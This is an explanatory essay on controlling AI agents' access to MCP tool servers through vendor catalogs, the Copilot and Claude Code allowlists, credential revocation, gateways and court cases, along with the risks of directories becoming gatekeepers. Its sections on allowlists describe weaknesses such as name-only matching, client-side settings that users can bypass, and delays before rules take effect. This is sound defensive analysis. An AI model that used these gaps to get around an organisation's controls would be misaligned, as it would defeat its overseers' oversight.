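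OpenAI also doesn't say whether a user can add a removed server again by its address. In Business and Enterprise workspaces, only owners and administrators can add custom apps. ChatGPT should refuse the connection if the server's domain is on OpenAI's list of malicious domains. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it adds the domains of removed apps to that list, or whether the ban on future calls applies to the server's address or only to the app as its developer registered it.

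### The end of ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI once withdrew a whole catalog, the original ChatGPT plugins, which it had introduced in March 2023. Each plugin described a developer's web service in a form that ChatGPT could read, so the model could request data from the service or use it to perform actions. From March 19, 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and the remaining plugin conversations ended on April 9.

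The closure took effect for everyone because OpenAI changed the client. ChatGPT's own software read the plugin descriptions and made the calls, and OpenAI removed that feature, so ChatGPT could no longer use a plugin even if someone had it installed or knew its address. If OpenAI had only emptied the plugin store, people with installed plugins might have kept using them.

The closure ended one way for ChatGPT to reach the developers' web services, but the services kept running and developers could reconnect them through custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, and they can call outside web services through "actions". OpenAI steered people towards custom GPTs, and its developer terms still covered actions in December 2025.

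OpenAI's closure of its plugins is strong evidence that a vendor can shut off a feature across its own product, but weaker evidence that a vendor would shut off one dangerous server. OpenAI had a replacement ready, and because it closed every plugin, it didn't have to work out which ones were harmful. To stop a single MCP server today, a vendor would have to recognize that server and make its client refuse it, even when a user adds it by address. The server would still work in other companies' clients, because they use the same protocol.

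## The view that each organisation should set its own allowlist

People who favour this approach want each organisation to write its own allowlist. An employer owns the laptops and pays for the accounts, so its administrators can set rules that staff cannot change. These rules can make a client refuse a server even when a member of staff types in its address, which removing the server from a vendor's catalog does not do.

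Supporters of this view argue that organisations face different risks. The bans on moving money in Anthropic's and OpenAI's catalogs apply to everyone, but an accounts department that pays hundreds of invoices a week may want the invoice server's payment tool, and may already have a second person check each payment. A hospital may not want any AI system to have access to its bank account. With its own allowlist, each can decide for itself. The hospital can also refuse a server that the catalogs accept, such as a well-tested mail connector that would send patients' letters through another company's machines.

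An allowlist also means that administrators only have to recognise the servers they want, because it blocks every server that nobody has approved, including private servers that no directory has listed. Keeping harmful servers out of a public directory requires somebody to recognise each harmful one.

Organisations still have to review the servers they allow. Cline, which makes a coding agent, recommends that most organisations use an allowlist instead of blocking all local servers, because developers keep their useful tools and somebody checks each server first. Its checklist includes reading the server's source code, examining its permissions and data access, and checking whether anyone still maintains it. That is a lot of work for a small company, and outsiders cannot read the code of most remote servers. Anthropic reminds administrators in *Control MCP server access for your organization*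 that its catalog review is not a security audit.

An organisation does have good information about how its own staff use tools. Claude Code can export records of which servers and tools people call, if an administrator turns that option on. The administrator could use these records to draw up the first allowlist, and later to notice that staff have started calling a payment tool on a server she approved for reading invoices.

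### "Registry only" in GitHub Copilot

In September 2025, GitHub began letting companies use a registry as an allowlist for Copilot, its coding assistant. An administrator sets up an internal registry and gives GitHub its address. Under the default policy, "Allow all", Copilot recommends the servers in the registry, but developers may use any others. Under "Registry only", Copilot runs only servers in the registry. The first version, described in GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*, enforced this restriction only in the test edition of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

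The method's weakness is in how Copilot recognises an approved server. At first, it checked only a local server's ID. GitHub acknowledged this limitation and promised a stricter check for October 2025, covering the command that starts the server, its arguments and its environment variables. That month, it extended the controls to three more groups of code editors, but GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025) still described matching by name.

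GitHub's next announcement, *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, extended enforcement to the standard edition of VS Code. According to GitHub, Copilot now checked remote servers by both name and address but local servers by name alone. GitHub therefore advised companies with strict security requirements to list only remote servers in their registries. In April 2026, *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* extended allowlist support to the command-line version of Copilot.

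By August 2026, GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* described only a weaker check, matching by name or ID, which users can bypass by editing configuration files. GitHub doesn't explain what became of the address check for remote servers. It may have dropped that check or described only the checks that every client performs. GitHub labels "Registry only" as "not the recommended method" for restricting servers and directs administrators to a newer allowlist. The newer allowlist checks commands and arguments, as GitHub had promised the registry method would.

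### GitHub's managed allowlist

The newer method uses a settings file that administrators control and users cannot override. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) announced the file on July 1, without rules for MCP servers. GitHub added an allowlist and a denylist in August. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, three clients enforced them at launch: VS Code, the Copilot app and the command-line version. JetBrains editors followed on August 18 (GitHub, 2026).

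An allowlist entry can identify a server by its web address, the command that starts it, or its name. GitHub includes names only for convenience and does not consider them a security control, because users can rename servers. Before comparing addresses, the client converts both to a standard form, for example by decoding characters written as numeric codes, so that different spellings of the same address match.

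GitHub designed these policies to "fail closed": if a policy is malformed or Copilot cannot verify it, Copilot blocks access instead of ignoring the policy. An administrator's typing error should therefore give staff too little access, not too much. Too little access is also easier to catch, because developers will complain when their tools stop working but might never mention a missing restriction.

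GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* compares the two methods:

| | "Registry only" | Managed allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| How Copilot recognises a server | By name or ID | By address, command or name |
| What the company must provide | Its own registry, running on the web | A settings file, which GitHub can host |
| Whom the rule covers | A whole enterprise or one organisation within it | A whole enterprise, with exceptions for teams |
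| Status | Public preview, "not prioritized for development" | Generally available |

According to the November 2026 version of GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a company can let individual teams replace its default allowlist. For example, the accounts team could use an invoice server's payment tool while Copilot blocked that server for everyone else. These exceptions fit the argument that people close to a risk should judge it.

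If a company uses both a registry and a managed allowlist in VS Code, the allowlist takes precedence from version 1.145, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* as it stood in November 2026. A server on the allowlist may run even if the registry doesn't include it, and the editor blocks a server that appears only in the registry. The registry then only helps developers find servers. The rule applies to servers that the editor manages itself, but not to those belonging to the separate process that runs some agent sessions.

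The managed lists do not cover every server. Administrators cannot use the denylist to block Copilot's own built-in servers, such as the one for GitHub. When Copilot works in GitHub's cloud, the lists also do not apply to servers that a code repository defines in a custom agent profile, a file that sets up a specialised version of the agent. For those servers, GitHub advises companies to block the necessary web domains with a firewall.

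### How Claude Code checks a server

Anthropic's Claude Code starts with no restrictions, so anyone who runs it can connect to any server. An administrator can then add an allowlist, a denylist or both. Each time Claude Code is about to load a server, it goes through three steps, which Anthropic described as follows in November 2026:

1. Merge the lists. Claude Code combines the allowlist entries from the administrator's, the user's and the project's settings into one allowlist. It does the same with the denylist entries. If the administrator has locked the allowlist, Claude Code keeps only her entries on it, but it always merges the denylists, so users can block more servers for themselves.
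2. Apply the denylist. If the server matches any entry, whether by address, command or name, Claude Code blocks it. No other setting can override this.
3. Apply the allowlist. If nobody has set an allowlist, the server loads. If there is one, Claude Code loads the server only if it matches.

Without the lock in the first step, users can extend the company's allowlist by adding entries to their own settings, which Anthropic calls a "soft allowlist". Copilot, by contrast, runs a server only if every allowlist permits it. Suppose one list permits servers A and B, and another permits B and C. Copilot would run only B. If the lists came from a company and one of its employees, Claude Code would load all three unless the administrator had locked the company's list.

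The allowlist does not apply to some servers, including most that the organisation itself supplies and built-in ones such as the server for Claude's Chrome extension. Servers that run inside the application that started the session are exempt from both the allowlist and the denylist.

### A server labelled "github"

Suppose a company wants its developers to use only GitHub's own server. The administrator writes an allowlist with one entry, the name "github", and locks it. A developer then adds a stranger's server, at a different address, and labels it "github". Claude Code matches the label to the list and loads the server. If the administrator had entered GitHub's address instead, Claude Code would have compared addresses and refused to load the stranger's server.

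| Server that the developer adds | List containing only the name "github" | List containing only GitHub's address |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's server, labelled "github" | Loads | Loads |
| GitHub's server, labelled "code" | Refused | Loads |
| A stranger's remote server, labelled "github" | Loads | Refused |
| A local server, labelled "github" | Loads | Refused |

An allowlist that checks only names lets through a stranger's server saved under an approved name, and blocks the approved server if a developer gives it another name. A developer who meant no harm could easily save the stranger's server under the approved name by following the stranger's installation instructions without thinking about it.

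In Claude Code, address entries in an allowlist take priority over names. Once the list contains any address, every remote server must match an address, even if its name is listed. Likewise, once the list contains any command, every local server must match a command. The two rules apply separately, so a list with the name "github" and one approved command limits local servers to that command but admits any remote server labelled "github". Microsoft documents the same priority for Copilot's managed list in VS Code.

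Administrators also need to write address entries carefully. Under the rules Anthropic described in November 2026, an address with a full host name and no port number covers only the standard port, the numbered channel that web traffic normally uses. This keeps an allowlist entry narrow, but a denylist entry written this way leaves the host's other ports open. Anthropic therefore shows administrators how to write an entry that covers every port.

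For local servers, Claude Code compares the whole command against the allowlist, including every argument in order, so it refuses a command with even one extra option. It doesn't compare the command's environment variables, although some of these can change what a program loads when it starts. Anthropic's remedy is for administrators to define the server themselves, including the variables.

A command can match the allowlist even if the code it runs has changed since it was reviewed. One entry in GitHub's sample policy approves a command that fetches the "latest" version of a package, so the command would still match if the publisher released a harmful version. Similarly, a remote server's approved address still matches after the operator adds a tool.

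### Fixed and empty server sets

An administrator can supply a fixed set of servers instead of checking what users add. She lists them in a file called managed-mcp.json and installs it, usually through the company's device management software, in a system folder that only someone with administrator rights can change. Claude Code then loads the servers in that file and blocks any that users try to add, including servers that come with plugins. By default, it also stops fetching the connectors attached to the user's Claude account.

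A file that lists no servers turns off nearly all use of MCP. The few exceptions include servers the company provides through a separate setting and servers the surrounding application registers for itself, such as the VS Code extension's own server. This is the simplest option for a company that wants coding help but doesn't want the agent to reach outside services through MCP, since nobody has to review anything.

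If the allowlist is empty, Claude Code refuses every server except built-in ones and those the organisation supplies, but if the administrator removes the allowlist from the settings, Claude Code loads every server that the denylist doesn't block. Copilot's managed settings work in the same way, except that removing the list in VS Code also brings back any "Registry only" policy.

Because the vendor writes the client, an update can change what an organisation's rules do. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked the servers in a fixed set against any allowlist, so an administrator could use the allowlist to block some of them. Since that version, most of those servers load without the check, starting without notice when each user first opens the new version. Anthropic's documentation explains this and advises administrators to put any servers they want to keep blocked on the denylist before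 anyone upgrades, but this helps only if they read the advice in time.

### What users see and when a change reaches them

When users try to add a restricted server from the command line, Claude Code shows an error with the reason. The error is "not allowed by enterprise policy" if the server is missing from the allowlist, and "explicitly blocked" if it is on the denylist. If the company has fixed the set of servers, users see that the company's configuration has exclusive control.

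Users who had already added a server get no such explanation when a new rule blocks it. The server disappears from their list, and they may assume it is broken and waste time trying to fix it. Anthropic advises administrators to tell affected users which servers the rule blocks. If a rule arrives during a session, users see a message about the policy only when they try to reconnect the server or turn it back on.

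How soon a rule reaches Claude Code depends on how the company delivers it. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, Claude Code can fetch a company's rules from Anthropic at startup and then check for changes every hour. If the company withdraws a server it supplied through these settings, a running interactive session disconnects from that server after reading the change, but an unattended run keeps the server until the run ends.

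Anthropic makes no equivalent promise about servers that users added themselves. It describes checks when Claude Code loads a server, reconnects to it or turns it back on, but doesn't state that a new denylist entry cuts off a server already in use. In an emergency, a block could therefore take up to an hour to reach a laptop, and the agent might go on using the server after that. To be sure the agent had stopped, the company would have to ask its staff to restart Claude Code.

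GitHub's delivery times are similar. In July 2026, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* said updated settings should apply within about an hour, or immediately if the user restarts the client or signs in again. Copilot's cloud agent follows the new settings from its next task (GitHub, 2026), so a cloud task already under way might finish under the old ones.

### Machines, accounts and clients beyond the allowlist

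These restrictions work only if the client receives the rules and enforces them. Anthropic describes the settings it delivers from its servers as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". It says they don't apply in some cases, including accounts outside the organisation, versions of Claude Code too old to fetch them, and sessions that reach the model through another company's cloud. On devices the organisation doesn't manage, users can bypass the settings without administrator rights.

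Claude Code can also run without the company's rules on a new machine. If it has never fetched them, a session may open before they arrive, and the session continues without them if the fetch fails. An administrator can require Claude Code to exit when the fetch fails, but then a network fault stops people from working. Microsoft reports a similar problem with Copilot's "Registry only" policy in VS Code, which doesn't restrict MCP if the first fetch fails.

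Rules installed directly on the device are stronger because the operating system can stop users from editing them, but they restrict only the devices that receive them. They also don't reach Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's own cloud, so a company whose staff work both on their devices and in that cloud has to deliver its rules by both methods. GitHub similarly warns that its settings file doesn't restrict machines that never receive it. Enforcement of the settings GitHub delivers itself depends on the user's licence. In July 2026, Copilot enforced them for people whose paid licence came from the enterprise or one of its organisations.

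A more basic limit is that each client has its own allowlist. Amp's *Enterprise Managed Settings* describes a separate file for that coding agent, with its own rules for permitting and blocking servers, and Cline has its own list as well. Even within Anthropic's products, the lists for Claude Code don't cover the connectors that the Claude desktop app passes to sessions on the user's machine. Administrators control those connectors from a different page. A company whose staff use four agents would need to write the same rule four times, in different formats, and update each copy whenever the rule changed.

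VS Code can run agents from several companies. Claude and OpenAI's Codex cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code turns both off by default while those settings apply. Since version 1.147, administrators have been able to allow them again. Microsoft warns that sessions with either agent then run without Copilot's MCP controls. A server that Copilot refuses might therefore work with Claude in the same window, unless the organisation has also set rules for Claude Code.

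Copilot and Claude Code also permit every server by default, so each organisation's administrator has to set any restrictions. Neither GitHub nor Anthropic reports in these manuals how many customers have done so. Many users have no administrator. A freelancer on an individual plan, for example, can write her own denylist but can also delete it.

Where an employer does enforce a list, it decides which risks to accept, and some of those risks fall on other people. A trading firm may approve a server that lets an AI system place orders, because the firm expects to profit. Neither company's allowlist prevents that choice. People who worry mainly about stolen company data can trust the employer's judgement, since the employer suffers the loss, but those who worry about what AI systems might do to outsiders have less reason to trust its list.

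An employer that wants to block a server for all its staff might prefer a single control that works whichever client they use, such as using a gateway on its network or cancelling the server's credentials.

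## The view that access is better cut at the service, the credential or the traffic path

Some people would cut off access at the service a tool depends on, rather than through registries, catalogs or allowlists. A tool that reads invoices, for example, works only while it can get records from an accounting service. Copies of the tool may run on rented machines and a thousand laptops, under a dozen names, but they all depend on that same service. If the service blocks their requests, every copy stops working, including those that no directory lists.

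Identifying what to block is also easier at the service. A directory's reviewer has to work out whether two packages are the same program, whereas the service checks the credential sent with each request. The service also receives the details of each request, so its logs would show an export of every customer's invoices even if the server's tool descriptions looked harmless.

Besides cancelling credentials, a company can shut down a remote server or send tool calls through a checkpoint that blocks some of them. These measures differ in who can take them and in how much else they interrupt.

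### Cancelling the credential

When a user approves an app through OAuth, the service normally issues two tokens. The app sends the access token with each request, and that token usually expires soon. The refresh token lasts longer and lets the app get new access tokens without asking the user again. To cut off the app, the service therefore has to cancel both tokens. With an API key, the service has only one string to cancel.

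How fast a cancellation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. If it looks up each token in its own records, the next request fails. Some services save that lookup by accepting any unexpired token that carries their signature, so a cancelled access token may keep working until it expires.

A service can cancel a credential without access to the machine that holds it, whether Anthropic stores it for one of Claude's remote connectors or an extension for Claude's desktop app keeps it on the user's device. Users can often do the same by revoking Claude's access in the service's settings.

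A service can also issue a weaker credential. If the accounting service let AI apps read invoices but never gave them permission to pay, the payment tool would fail in every copy of the invoice server and in every client, while the reading tools would keep working. How well this works depends on how finely the service divides its permissions. If a connector doesn't specify the permissions it needs, Claude requests the ones published by the service's login system, which Anthropic warns may be broader than necessary.

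Cancelling a token doesn't stop the user from approving the app again, so a service that wants to keep an app out must also refuse to issue it new tokens. The service can single out an app only if the app has its own identity. If a user pastes a personal key into a local server, the service may see only that key, and cancelling it could break the user's other software too.

### Salesforce and the Drift app

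In August 2025, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had to cut off Drift, a marketing app from Salesloft that many of its customers used. Drift connected to Salesforce with OAuth tokens, as many remote MCP servers connect to the services behind them, though it was not an MCP server itself. An intruder obtained some of these tokens and used them to steal large amounts of data between August 8 and 18, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Salesforce customers targeted in data theft campaign via compromised Drift integration*.

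Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) covers most stages of the response. Google, whose threat researchers investigated the thefts, gives the date the companies cancelled the tokens.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens | Existing connections stopped |
| By August 26 | Salesforce removed Drift from AppExchange, its app marketplace | Customers could no longer find Drift there |
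| August 28, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disabled the connection between Drift and its platform | No customer could connect through Drift |
| August 28, later | Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's other integrations | Salesloft's other apps stopped too |
| September 7 | Salesforce restored Salesloft's integrations, except Drift | Only Drift stayed disabled |

Cancelling the tokens made the stolen ones useless. Removing the app from the marketplace could not have done that, because the affected customers had already installed it. But cancelling the tokens did not by itself block Drift. Jones wrote in The Register that administrators would have to re-authenticate their connections, which implies that they could still reconnect Drift. Salesforce prevented this eight days later by disabling the connection itself.

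The case supports the view that a service owner can stop an app for everyone, but the companies did not cancel the tokens until two days after the last reported theft. The later measures also affected customers of Salesloft's other products, which stayed disconnected for about ten days.

Salesforce did much the same in November 2025, when it detected unusual activity involving apps from another company, Gainsight. It cancelled all the apps' active tokens and temporarily removed the apps from AppExchange, according to BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances*. BeyondMachines traces that attack to the earlier Drift breach. If that is correct, the August response stopped Drift but did not contain all the damage the intruder had made possible.

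### Asana's suspension of its own server

Asana, which makes project management software, had a simpler task because it ran both the service and the MCP server. A bug, apparently present since the server's release on May 1, 2025, might have let some users read other customers' data.

In a notice to customers quoted by the security company UpGuard, Asana said it discovered the bug on June 4 and immediately took the server down. Lyons reports in The Register that the server was offline from June 5 to June 17. Time zones or the way Asana recorded the maintenance may explain the different starting dates. Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected around 1,000 accounts, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025).

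When Asana suspended its server, every client lost access at once, however users had added it. Asana didn't have to ask any AI company to remove a listing or any employer to change an allowlist. It could also repair the code during the suspension and bring the same server back, so users didn't need to find a replacement.

The suspension also cut off people who had used the server without trouble for nearly two weeks. They had to wait for an explanation until Asana notified customers on June 16, twelve days after it found the bug. As with Drift, the control was quick once somebody noticed the problem, but here noticing it took almost five weeks.

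Suspending a server restricts access less than cancelling credentials does when other servers use the same service. If an accounting company closes its own MCP server, an independent developer's server can still fetch invoices through the company's ordinary API. To stop that server too, the company would have to cancel the developer's credentials or close the API, which other software may depend on.

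### Gateways and operating systems

An employer usually can't shut down another company's server, and it may not want to cancel credentials that staff need for other work. It can instead route staff tool calls through a gateway on its network, so one rule covers every client they use.

Several products work this way. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Lasso Security that sits between clients and servers and enforces a central access policy. Another, from eqtylab, adds approval workflows and keeps a record for audits. A third, MCP-Guard, examines traffic in three stages. It first blocks messages that match known attack patterns, then uses a trained detector to look for subtler attacks, and finally asks a language model to judge the uncertain cases.

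Gateways that only enforce access rules don't need to analyze a server's code, but somebody has to specify what they should block. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that such products don't inherently detect malicious intent and serve mainly to limit the damage. If an administrator has approved an invoice server and it starts leaking data through an approved tool, the gateway will forward the calls until she changes the rule.

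An accident at Salesforce shows how much a traffic rule can stop. On July 24, 2026, customers' connections to the MCP service for its Marketing Cloud product began to fail at about 13:20 UTC. Salesforce found that a change to a traffic policy had blocked the service's machines, and later traced the fault to the retirement of a related service, which had removed a shared route out of the network. The connections were restored at 19:28, after about six hours. A deliberate block at the same point would presumably have worked just as well, whichever client the customers used.

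A gateway controls only the traffic that reaches it, so the employer also has to stop its machines from connecting to servers directly. Keeping the service's credentials inside the gateway adds protection, because a client connecting by another route then has nothing to log in with.

A client's calls to a local server don't pass through a gateway. The operating system is better placed to restrict local servers because it starts every program on the computer and controls which files and network addresses each may use. It can refuse to launch a local server or block its connection to the accounting service. The operating system's maker could also route calls between AI applications and local servers through a system component that asks for consent or applies an employer's rules.

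An operating-system control of this kind could cover every client on a machine, but it also has gaps. The system needs a way to tell which programs are MCP servers, since they look like ordinary software to it. An agent can use the command line to reach a service without MCP, and a component that checks only MCP calls would miss this. On a computer that nobody else manages, the owner can usually change the settings.

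### How the layers compare

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compare a wider range of places to put a defence. They collected 49 kinds of attack on MCP systems and assigned each a primary layer, the earliest point at which somebody has enough authority and information to prevent it. A secondary layer limits the harm if the first defence fails.

Their main example is a "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. Registry reviewers check the server first, but they can judge only what the developer submitted and cannot refuse a server for something it hasn't yet done. The harmful behaviour appears later, when the tool runs, and the AI application is the first place where anyone can observe it. This supports the case for controls that act on each call.

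The researchers then judged which attacks each of 13 existing defence tools could address. The table shows the best result at each layer and the number of tools that addressed no attacks at that layer.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Most attacks covered by one tool | Tools covering none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model and its training | 44% | 5 of 13 |
| AI application | The software that turns the model's output into actions | 38% | 3 of 13 |
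| Client component | The part of the application that talks to a server | 36% | 5 of 13 |
| Server | The tools and the machine that runs them | 50% | 3 of 13 |
| Transport | The network connection between them | 50% | 10 of 13 |
| Registry and supply chain | Listings, packages and updates | 100% | 4 of 13 |

Lasso Security's gateway had the best result at both the transport and application layers, where the other tools were generally weaker. It covered none of the registry attacks, so a company using it would still need another way to keep out deceptive packages.

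These percentages are rough. They record whether a tool is in a position to address an attack, not how often it succeeds, and the transport layer contains only four attacks. The registry figure is especially doubtful. Rostamzadeh and colleagues say ToolHive, a product for deploying MCP servers, covers every registry attack, but their attack-by-attack table shows it covering none. They also conclude that registries remain poorly defended, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 100%.

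The larger problem for the argument about services is that the six layers don't include the outside service. The comparison leaves out the accounting company and its power to cancel tokens, so it can't show whether revocation works better than delisting. It also doesn't cover a server that works as advertised but gives an AI system more power than somebody thinks wise. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend stricter checks in the AI application, safer network connections and better control of updates in registries, rather than a single layer, because no one party controls the whole system.

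### Amazon and agents that use the customer's account

Everything so far assumes that the service can tell an AI system from its human customer. Amazon can't easily do so in its dispute with Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that shops for the user and needs no listing in any registry. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the store, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Because the assistant works inside the customer's own Amazon account, Amazon has no separate token for Perplexity to cancel.

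Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself with a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon then sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

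On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because it thought Amazon would probably win the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction and then overturned it on August 4.

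The appeals court held that, under the hacking laws, it is probably the user who "accesses" Amazon, with help from Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's broader reading of the law. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents. Their reasoning might not protect an agent that visits the store from its maker's own machines.

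Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law instead. By December 1, the trial judge had narrowed the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The dispute was therefore still open, and no injunction from the original case was in force.

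None of this obliged Amazon to serve AI agents. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon evidently recognises at least some of Muse's visits in another way, though how many it misses is unknown.

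A service that can block dangerous agents can also block agents that cost it money, so its reasons for refusing may have little to do with safety. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, although Meta's launch announcement had said that the assistant cannot see passwords. But Constantin also reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to exclude agents because they don't look at advertising.

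### Tools with no service behind them, and services that act alone

Some tools don't depend on an outside service. A local server may edit files, run commands or search documents that are already on the user's computer. These jobs don't use a token that a company could cancel. An agent with such a server could delete a year's accounts from a laptop, and only the client, the operating system or the user could stop it. Similarly, once an AI system has fetched data such as invoices to the laptop, the accounting service can refuse new requests but can't stop a local tool from reading the copies.

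A service's owner can cut off access only to that service. The Drift breach also involved Drift Email, a separate integration with Google's email accounts. The intruder used its tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of accounts, but Google confirmed this only on August 28, eight days after Salesloft and Salesforce had cancelled theirs. Google then revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the integration, according to its statement in Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft*. Each stolen key also had to be cancelled separately, and Google reported that the intruder was looking for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data-storage company.

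This makes the service a good place to stop one kind of access but a poor place to suspend an entire AI system. Cutting off a coding agent that used thirty services would require persuading thirty owners, each of whom would decide how much evidence was enough and have paying customers to consider. The agent's vendor or the user's employer could do more by changing the client once, at least for the copies they control.

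It also matters whether another service could do the same job. A company's invoices may exist only in its accounting service, so if that service blocks an agent, the agent has almost no other way to reach them. Many services let an agent search the web or send a message, so if one blocks it, the user can connect another.

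## The objection that strong directories become gatekeepers

The operator of a tool directory can remove harmless tools as easily as dangerous ones, and its motives may be mixed. When Amazon blocks shopping agents, for example, it may be protecting its customers, its advertising income or both. A directory operator might exclude a competitor, obey an official who has no right to demand a removal, or mistake a legitimate server for a malicious one. Greater control over access increases both the operator's ability to protect users and its ability to harm developers. If an AI company stopped its users from adding servers by address, removing a malicious server from the catalog would protect more people, but a wrongful removal would do more damage to the server's developer.

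Suppose an AI company launches its own bookkeeping feature and, a month later, removes an outside developer's invoice server from its catalog, citing "security reasons". The developer can't easily tell whether the company found a flaw or wanted to remove a competitor. Terms like Anthropic's permit removal for any reason, so the company doesn't have to show anyone evidence of a flaw.

Honest operators make mistakes as well, and when few servers are malicious, wrongful removals can outnumber correct ones. In a hypothetical catalog of 1,000 servers, ten of them malicious, a scanner that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 29 servers, about 20 of them legitimate. Unless somebody checks the flagged servers before the operator acts, most of the removals will be wrong.

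### Tusikov on private regulation

Natasha Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) describes how large internet companies came to act as regulators on behalf of trademark and copyright owners. The Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill, would have given those owners more say over how people use the internet, but its supporters withdrew it after millions of people joined an online protest on January 18, 2012. According to York University's page about the book, a small group of corporations then put much of the bill into practice anyway through secret handshake agreements, with tacit backing from the US and other governments.

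Bannerman's (2019) review of the book *Chokepoints* names Google, eBay, GoDaddy and PayPal among the companies that together control large parts of internet search, online marketplaces, advertising, domain names and payments. A brand owner may find it hard to sue a seller of fake handbags in another country, but a search engine can hide the seller's shop and a payment company can cut off its income, both without a court order.

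In *Internet Firms as Global Regulators*, a chapter on the same agreements, Tusikov concludes that officials from the US, the UK and the European Commission played a central role in pressing the companies to adopt them. The agreements were non-binding and served the strategic interests of states as well as the financial interests of rights holders. Tusikov's dissertation, also titled *Chokepoints*, dates the companies' and officials' work on counterfeit goods to between 2010 and 2013, so some of it probably began before the bill failed.

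Tusikov's complaint is about democratic accountability. A legislature debates a bill in public, and people harmed by the resulting law can challenge it in court. An informal agreement that companies carry out under their own terms of service allows neither public debate nor a court challenge. The seller may learn only that a payment company has closed his account, not who asked for it. The government can deny ordering the closure, while the company can say it was enforcing its own policy.

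Tusikov wrote before AI tool directories existed, but her account fits some of their features. A few companies make the most widely used AI assistants, and their terms already let them remove tools at will, so they could carry out an informal agreement without new legal powers. A server that one client refuses can still work in another. A denylist shared by the makers of all the main clients would fix that weakness, but it would also give officials and powerful companies a single place to apply pressure. The clients' makers do not appear to have agreed on any such list.

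The comparison is weaker when it comes to demand for removals. Rights holders had pressed internet companies for years to act against counterfeits, and they stood to gain money from each removal. No equally organised group seems to be asking for MCP servers to be removed, although a bank or shop that dislikes AI agents might later want this.

### Apple and the apps that track immigration agents

In 2025, Apple removed a lawful app after a US official demanded it, according to both the app's developer and the official. The app, ICEBlock, let iPhone users report where they had seen agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Apple had reviewed it and admitted it to the App Store by April 2025, but removed it on October 2 after months of criticism from the administration. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News the same day that her department had contacted Apple "demanding" the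 removal. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025) called this a rare case of an app being removed at the US federal government's request.

Much of this account of Apple's dealings with the developer, Joshua Aaron, comes from EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and a private firm filed on his behalf. It gives one side of a lawsuit, but it quotes Apple's messages at length. Apple told Aaron that he had broken its guideline against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content, and said that law enforcement had supplied information showing the violation. Aaron asked Apple to reverse the decision. Apple refused the next day and never showed him the information.

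Aaron therefore received notice, a reason and an answer to his appeal, but none of these helped him because he couldn't contest evidence he hadn't seen. Apple also seems to have stretched its own rule. The guideline covers content "likely" to harm people, whereas Apple wrote that ICEBlock "can be used" to harm officers. Map apps that show drivers where police are waiting would also fit the second description, and according to the complaint, Apple left those in its store.

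People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it but could no longer update it or download it again. Apple allows no other official way to install an iPhone app in the United States, so the complaint calls the App Store "essentially the sole gateway" to iPhone users there. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, compares the case with HKmap Live, which Apple removed in 2019. HKmap Live also had a website, and Apple pointed out that people could still add it to an iPhone's home screen. ICEBlock had no website, so Tsai expected the removal to kill it eventually.

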